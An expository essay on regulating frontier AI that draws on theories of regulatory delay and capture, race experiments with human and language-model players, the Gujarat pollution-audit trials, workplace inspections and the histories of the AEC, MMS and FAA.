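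Delay does harm even when the technology isn't changing. Stigler cites a study that found natural gas prices 5 to 6 percent higher in sales across state lines than in sales within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. It is less certain that procedures have seriously slowed rule-making in general. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in 2012 on federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found the evidence that they had mixed and fairly weak. But a pace that is tolerable for gas pipelines may be too slow for AI. If developers release a new generation of models every year and a rule takes three years to write, the rule will apply to models that officials had not seen when they started writing it.

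Removing the procedures would also make it easier for companies to capture an agency. Moss and Carpenter count public comment, White House review and the courts among the existing defences against capture. Comment periods let scientists and consumer groups see what an agency is planning, and judges can strike down a rule that the evidence does not support. An agency that could rewrite its rules in a week would keep up with AI more easily, but a company that had won over its officials could get the rules it wanted just as quickly.

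### Blame for harm, little credit for benefit

In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman argued that even honest and capable drug regulators are too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of delay. When an approved drug kills a patient, the victim is known and the family may hire a lawyer, but patients who die while a good drug is still under review may never learn that it could have saved them. Critics make a similar argument about nuclear power. Olson's reasoning supports both arguments, because the people who would benefit from a new product are scattered and often cannot know who they are.

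Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model has a 95% chance of bringing the public a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected value to the public is 95 − 50, or 45, so the regulator should approve the release. But an official who gets credit for a tenth of the benefit and blame for all the harm has an expected payoff of 9.5 − 50, or −40.5, and so blocks it.

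Now suppose the harm would be 4,000. The release is worth 95 − 200, or −105, so the regulator should block it. A captured official who counts all the benefit but only a tenth of the harm gets 95 − 20, or 75, and approves it.

| Who is judging | Value if the harm is 1,000 | Value if the harm is 4,000 | Approves if the harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 45 | −105 | 1,900 |
| Official who fears blame | −40.5 | −190.5 | 190 |
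| Captured official | 90 | 75 | 19,000 |

An official who fears blame wrongly blocks every release with a possible harm between 190 and 1,900, while a captured official wrongly approves every release with a possible harm between 1,900 and 19,000.

These errors call for opposite remedies. Fearful officials need to worry more about delay, and captured officials need to worry more about harm. A deadline for each decision could help with the first problem, as could legal protection for officials if a reasonable approval turns out badly. For the second, Stigler thought it was useless to preach to officials. He argued that reformers would have to change the regulator's political support and reward its officials for something other than serving the industry.

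A remedy aimed at the wrong bias makes things worse. A deadline gives a captured official an excuse to approve a model without examining it properly, and a public inquiry after every accident makes a fearful official more fearful. The two biases could also cancel out. An official who counted a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm would always decide correctly, but only because the fractions happened to match. Laffont and Tirole found that the distortions caused by several interest groups may add up instead of cancelling.

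An unbiased official could make either mistake by misjudging the odds. If the harm is 1,000, the release stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm passes about 9 percent. If the harm is 4,000, the limit is about 2.4 percent, so an official who estimates a 5 percent risk at 2 percent will wrongly approve the release.

Better tests would help with all three problems. If a test showed for certain whether a model would cause harm, the fearful official would approve a safe model, because releasing it would bring a gain of 10. The captured official would block a model certain to do 4,000 of harm, because even this official would count its release as a loss of 400. Real tests leave some doubt, so bias can still affect the decision, and a captured official might hide a bad result.

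### The case against AI regulation

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, uses several of these theories to argue that government involvement would probably make AI more dangerous and less useful. He expects politicians to ignore the harm from a global catastrophe because most of it would fall outside any one country and after the next election. They would pay more attention, he argues, to small, organised groups that want protection from AI. At a 2023 Senate hearing on AI, for example, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. He also expects governments to keep developing military AI whatever rules they impose on companies.

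Tabarrok thinks even successful campaigners might regret what they achieve. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. He says oil and gas projects have exemptions from the act that solar and wind farms lack, so a law meant to protect the environment now delays clean energy. He thinks AI safety campaigners should not expect to do much better, especially if they want developers to obtain permits.

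One reader objected that companies are just as short-sighted as politicians. Tabarrok replied that the value of a business depends on its future profits, which gives its owners a reason to look ahead. For example, a retiring farmer who has ruined the soil gets less for the farm. But the price of an AI company reflects only the harm that the company expects to pay for, so this incentive doesn't address the harm that others bear. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly flawed, but doubts that governments can be relied on to improve them.

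Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, shared much of the worry about capture but thought no regulation would be worse. He preferred rules that would be hard to corrupt, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their arguments that those systems are safe. He thought requirements for tests and safeguards carried a high risk of capture. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that drastic rules might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments were worse than companies at making AI safe.

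Another participant, Matthew Barnett, suggested that a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today, because about 0.7 percent of people died each year before the pandemic. Kokotajlo thought that a pause at the right moment would reduce the risk by at least ten points. Barnett's figure assumes that advanced AI would soon prevent nearly all deaths, so it is a high estimate of how many people would die because of a pause. But the disagreement is mostly about how much a pause would reduce the risk.

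Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, relies more on the arguments about knowledge and pace. He doubts that mandatory safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology changes so fast. He would instead require developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to share these confidentially with a government body that could demand fixes before a problem became a public crisis. He warns that even this could become "compliance theater", with companies producing paperwork that makes nobody safer.

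If confidentiality means that only a few officials see the records, nobody else can tell when those officials ignore a warning. This is similar to the problem Laffont and Tirole describe. Kokotajlo's proposal for public reporting avoids it, but could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model.

Koonin also questions whether a regulator would have enough leverage. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. A company that moved would still have to follow the rules of any country where it wanted to sell, but a published model could not be recalled.

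Koonin disagrees with those who expect regulators to block too much. He thinks doctors, farmers, software developers and others who benefit from AI are too numerous and vocal for any government to restrain its development for long. The theory of over-caution assumes that these people stay quiet. Each view may be right about a different system, licensing or recall. People notice when a regulator withdraws a tool they use every day, but not when it delays one they have never tried. Over-caution is therefore more likely under licensing, and public pressure to leave a risky model alone is more likely under a recall system.

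### How common capture really is

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss accept that capture is a real threat but argue that people assert it far more often than they prove it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected.

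Closer study has also weakened the evidence for a famous case of regulatory capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competition. Moss and Carpenter report that research for their book found essentially no evidence of this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

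They also caution that an industry can benefit from a decision without having captured the regulator. Regulators of a complicated industry depend on it for information, and may favour it while honestly trying to serve the public. They may also absorb the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An AI regulator staffed by former developers would be vulnerable to this even if none of them wanted to return to the industry.

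The evidence is thin on both sides. Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, called empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true when they wrote. They suspect that severe capture is rare, but an article in ProMarket, an economics publication, acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to measure it. The lack of proof of capture is therefore weak evidence that regulators are independent.

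Policy should depend on whether a partly captured regulator is still better than none. Moss and Carpenter call capture "weak" if the regulation still does more good than harm and "strong" if it does not. Suppose a safety rule would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 40. If industry influence wastes 30 of the benefits, the rule is still worth 30. If it wastes 70, the rule does a net harm of 10, and the government should either fix the capture or scrap the rule. Arguing for no AI regulator therefore requires showing that capture would be strong, not just that companies would have some influence.

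Electing regulators instead of appointing them may help. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, found that US states whose voters elect regulators have policies more favourable to consumers. They argue that when politicians appoint regulators, voters judge those politicians on many other issues, so regulation gets little attention. But elected AI regulators would have a stake in speed whenever an AI boom was popular.

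The right defence against regulatory failure depends on its cause. One established proposal is to divide oversight of an industry among several agencies, so that a company has to win over all of them to keep a secret. This could work well if officials are tempted to collude. But Moss and Carpenter, drawing on the political scientist Nolan McCarty, point out that it could backfire if the problem is a lack of expertise, because each agency would have fewer experts and would depend even more on the industry. For example, splitting the European Union's small evaluation unit for frontier models in two might reduce the risk of corruption but also make it easier for companies to mislead the evaluators.

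## Experiments on racing and on outside inspection

The race models predict that competitors will take too little care, and the theories of capture predict that inspectors will favour whoever can reward them. Researchers have tested the first prediction in online games with prizes of a few pounds, and the second at working factories, other workplaces and garages. The inspection studies are stronger evidence because they took place in real settings, although none of them involved AI.

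### A race between online players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 340 people play a two-person race. They found the players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player received £2 and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

Two players took the role of companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round, with 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

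Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback from Unsafe development, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair of players. The expected points in the table are for a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, and the last column leaves out the first round.

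| Maximum chance of a setback | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | How often players chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect less than an eighth of what two safe players would get, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They had some reason to, because a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race, that round carries a 10 percent chance of a setback but raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99. Each player therefore gains by being slightly less careful than the other, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

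Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and people who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often in the race. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved, and that group took somewhat more risks.

They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one version of their analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

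The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that haste spreads between competitors than that the one who is behind starts it.

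The game has bigger gaps as evidence about companies. Every player had a rival, so the results can't show how many risks people would have taken without one. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game left out harm to the public, which is the main reason for wanting a regulator. Players also couldn't talk to each other or make agreements. They had two minutes for each decision, whereas a company can take months and consult lawyers. A game with small prizes also can't show whether billions of dollars would make people more careful than £2 does or more tempted to win.

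The game does count against the hopeful idea in Fudenberg and Koh's model that competitors will slow down once they have enough to lose. Many players kept taking risks even when the danger to their own winnings was very high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, funded Han's work on the study, though the paper clearly reports the failed predictions.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54 percent, but players with similar averages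 can play very differently. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two.

After the first round, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This is close to what a simple evolutionary model predicts. In that model, players copy whatever strategy earns most, and at its main settings they play Unsafe 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 2 percent at the highest. People changed their behaviour far less as the risk rose.

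The instructions given to the models affected their choices even more than the rules did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, the models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. Language models are poor substitutes for human managers in experiments like this because whoever writes the instructions largely decides the result.

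### Inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect

The most direct test of whether inspectors' pay affects their reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured each plant's emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the state pollution regulator. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could check the same plant more than three years in a row.

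By 2009, hardly anyone involved trusted the audit reports. Plants that disclosed a price had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit scheme for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers', ranging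 from 35,000 rupees for the worst matches to 52,500 for the best.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also visited plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. The engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had put 73 percent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading was legal but not suspiciously low. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

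Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that the plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that they hadn't chosen and that didn't pay them. So more honest firms joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that how inspectors are selected and paid can change what they report.

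The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Without checks on the readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers, and auditors known for leniency would still have won business if plants had continued to choose their own.

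About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the result, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

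The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up most because an honest report put them at much greater risk of severe action by the regulator. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had the plant's utilities cut off in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 50 percent above the limit.

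Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effect might fade if the engineers who did the checks began to collude with the auditors. The reform did not reduce evasion, since roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report under either set of rules.

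Supporters of AI regulation can point out that removing a conflict of interest in this trial made inspectors much more truthful. Opponents can reply that the scheme the trial fixed was itself government regulation, and that it had produced false information for years despite its penalties and safeguards.

Customers can also pressure inspectors just by going elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State, where drivers choose who tests their car. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

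This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned the competitors at random, and areas with many stations might differ from others in ways that the researchers could not fully account for. But the lost customers fit the obvious explanation that drivers want a pass and so have a reason to avoid strict stations. Competition usually improves a service by giving customers what they want, but it may make an inspection worse when the customer is the one being inspected. More private AI auditors would therefore not necessarily make audits stricter if developers could choose among them.

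### What more inspections achieve

Even honest inspectors achieve little if they visit the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), reports a second trial in Gujarat, which tested the regulator's own inspections. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at some plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. An environmental engineer and a scientist made each visit, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of public policies. Plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others.

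Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits were poorly targeted, because they uncovered fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. The regulator concentrated its own visits heavily on plants it suspected of violations. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers fitted a model to the results and estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

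In Gujarat, letting officials choose whom to inspect did more good than harm, even though their information about pollution was poor. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent capture by limiting what officials can decide. Requiring inspectors to visit every company the same number of times stops them from sparing their friends, but also from using what they know. An AI regulator could easily visit every frontier developer, since there are so few, but its staff would still have to decide which of a model's many possible dangers to investigate.

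Both Gujarat trials measured pollution. A California study of workplace safety inspections also looked at whether they damaged the businesses. This is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that already have problems. Comparing those workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate. But California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random.

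Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business.

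These inspectors worked for the state, and the employers neither chose nor paid them. The result is evidence against the view that outside inspection must hurt business, although a study of this size could miss small losses. It is less relevant to the worry about over-cautious licensing, because the inspectors visited workplaces that were already operating and did not decide whether a new product could go on sale.

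### Whether the results apply to AI

The basic problem in Gujarat could easily arise in AI, because an evaluator paid by developers has the same reason to please them as the auditors had to please the factories. The pressure may be even stronger in AI, because an evaluator has only a handful of possible clients, while an auditor who upset one factory in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others.

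The solution is harder to copy, because it relied on checking the auditors' measurements. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the regulations set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. No comparable instrument measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Test results can depend on how testers word their questions, which tools they give the model and how long they keep trying.

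The study of language models in the race game includes a small example of this problem. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game through several stories without changing its rules. Some stories changed how often the model chose Unsafe by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but the stories made no difference when Q meant Safe.

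In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was equally uneven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A tester who asked only about the rules would have concluded that it understood the game. The two tests show how two honest testers could reach different conclusions about the same model, though neither test involved a dangerous ability and stronger models may be more consistent.

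This makes dishonesty harder to prove. If one team reports that a model cannot help with a cyberattack and a second team then gets it to do so, the first report was wrong, but the first team may just have had less skill or less time. If neither team finds anything, the model may still have the ability. A regulator could pay evaluators for agreeing with a second team, as in Gujarat, but they might then learn to run the tests they expect the second team to run. It could instead pay them for finding dangers that others had missed, but that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

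An outsider can check some parts of an AI audit much as an auditor measures a factory's smoke. For example, an outsider can check whether an AI company ran the tests it promised, protects a model's weights in the way it describes, and reported an incident on time. For these questions, assigned auditors, central payment and surprise checks could work much as they did in Gujarat.

However, frequent changes of auditor would leave each one less time to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. A frontier developer is probably that kind of client. Longer assignments would give evaluators that time, but they would also give them time to make friends at the company and start to see things its way.

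AI inspections would also be difficult to evaluate. The researchers in California could detect a 9 percent fall in injuries because they had hundreds of workplaces to compare and injuries are common. There are only a few frontier developers, and a catastrophe might never happen even if nobody inspected them. Researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as security breaches, and assume that whatever reduces those also makes a catastrophe less likely.

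Accurate reports may also change little if a developer has nothing to fear from them. In the year before the Gujarat audit trial, the regulator had utilities cut off at about one plant in ten, so the plants knew that a bad report could be expensive. An AI evaluator without a regulator to act on its findings would have to rely on publicity. That might be enough if customers left a developer after a bad result, but the Gujarat trial did not test this, because its auditors reported to the plants and the regulator.

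## Agencies told to promote an industry and police it

A regulator can take no money from companies and still favor their industry's growth because the law requires it to promote the industry. Critics call a duty to both promote an industry and police its safety a dual mandate. Congress has created several, often while a technology was so new that the few people who understood it also wanted to develop it. Official inquiries have examined three American agencies that had dual mandates. One licensed nuclear reactors, one oversaw offshore drilling and one certified airliners.

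### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's near-monopoly on nuclear technology by letting private companies build and run reactors. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the rush to develop nuclear power mainly to national rivalry. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, even though the country did not urgently need the electricity. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke of a "nuclear power race".

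In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported privately that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he intended to go to the ground-breaking ceremony.

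Murray revealed the experts' doubts to Congress the next day. The AEC refused to show their report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only in confidence. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settled the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant such a permit, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

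Congressional staff considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because it would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, a 1957 law made the experts' reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same law gave reactor owners $500 million of government accident insurance. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant if the government didn't provide this insurance.

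The new openness did not cover the AEC's own research. By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than any they had run. If a large reactor lost its cooling water, molten fuel might break through the containment building, so safety depended on an emergency system that would flood the core. The AEC had hardly tested such systems, partly because it had moved money from this research to breeder reactors. In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The result was worrying but far from conclusive, because the test core was only 9 inches long and a power reactor's is 144 inches.

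The AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from its oversight committee. Utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The agency published temporary standards for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When the news came out, some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared the critics' doubts about those standards. After 135 days of hearings, the AEC made small but important changes to the standards.

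By then the AEC's safety staff had their own division and offices. But the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both safety and promotion, as Gross (1976) pointed out in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. They also had far more money for promotion. In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8 percent (Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, 1974). Its share had reached 14 percent by 1974, when Congress abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

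The Senate committee insisted that the new regulator have its own safety researchers so that it would not rely on evidence from the agency developing reactors. Conflict of interest was one reason for the split, but after the Arab oil embargo Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster.

Walker and Wellock, in a history published by the NRC, credit its predecessor, the AEC, with cautious engineering assumptions and 20 years of conscientious regulation. In their account, the AEC's bias showed mostly when the evidence was uncertain. Officials found it easier to assume that someone would eventually solve a safety problem than that someone would build a reactor.

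### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) lost its role after one of the worst oil spills in history, whereas the AEC lost its licensing role without a disaster that killed members of the public. Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 to expand offshore drilling, according to Grossman (2011). Federal law called for "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil, subject to environmental safeguards. MMS leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced safety rules on the same companies.

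On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and concluded that the companies could have prevented it. The commissioners also blamed the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which they said had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Commission co-chair Bob Graham said the desire for revenue had "consistently" taken priority over safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

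The commissioners' more specific findings suggest ignorance as much as greed. MMS's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation. Before the blowout, the rig's crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was leaking. MMS had no rule requiring the test and no guidance on how to interpret it. Its staff took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's plan for temporarily closing the well. They may have approved it that quickly because the agency wanted the revenue, or because nobody there knew what to look for.

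Personal conflicts of interest are better documented. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general described an MMS inspector who examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there and reported no violations. Separating safety from leasing would not have stopped companies from offering inspectors jobs.

Within weeks of the blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar began to separate MMS's safety, leasing and revenue work. Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, thought the first reorganisation did not go far enough, because every division still reported to the same senior official. In 2011 the department set up separate bureaus for leasing and safety but, as at the AEC, did not fully separate their leadership, and both bureaus came under one assistant secretary. Graham and Reilly's commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, with a head who served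 a fixed term.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 1958 law that created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it to promote aviation and regulate its safety. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics argued that the agency's duty to promote aviation was compromising its regulation of safety. That October, Congress removed language about promoting aviation from the FAA's mandate, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*.

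The members of Congress who negotiated the final text explained that they intended the change only to address any public perception of a conflict, not to alter the FAA's organisation or functions. Twelve years later, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* (2008) still had a section headed "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce", directing the head of the FAA to encourage civil aviation.

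The FAA also continued to let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose which of its employees did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 employees involved. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking this work back from manufacturers would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

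In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the first crash killed 189 people and the second killed 157.

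The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

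After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, a decision that Boeing's silence does not explain. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

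The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, which made the problem harder to blame on misconduct. The FAA lacked adequate guidance on adding new technology to an old design, and its staff did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. The agency accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, but the auditors doubted that it could spot the next serious problem among the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf.

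A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure. These tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again. Democrats ran the House inquiry and Republicans ran the Senate one, so party politics is unlikely to explain why both criticised the FAA.

In December 2020 Congress let manufacturers keep choosing employees to act for the FAA, but it required the agency to approve them and created penalties for managers who pressured them. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA's new head, Mike Whitaker, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off".

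### Whether removing the duty was enough

In 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, but two decades later the agency failed to catch the flaw in the 737 MAX. Removing the duty was clearly not enough to prevent such a failure. The case is still a poor test of whether the duty does harm, because Congress changed little else at the time. It is better evidence that a regulator can favour an industry without being clearly told to promote it.

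The FAA depended on Boeing for information and for much of its workforce. Boeing selected and employed the people who checked its designs, as companies in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. Congress had encouraged this arrangement, and it passed a law expanding delegation in October 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

An AI regulator short of experts might be tempted to do the same and let a developer's own employees certify its models. This would be almost the reverse of using embedded evaluators, whose jobs would depend on someone outside the company.

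Splitting an agency also does not settle who controls the new regulator, or remove the president's own stake in speed. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and had its own commissioners, but the president appointed them. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

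### The falling accident rate

Flying became much safer while the FAA had these problems. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that airline passengers worldwide faced a 1 in 350,000 risk of death each time they boarded a flight between 1968 and 1977. The risk fell to 1 in 1.3 million between 1988 and 1997, and to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes.

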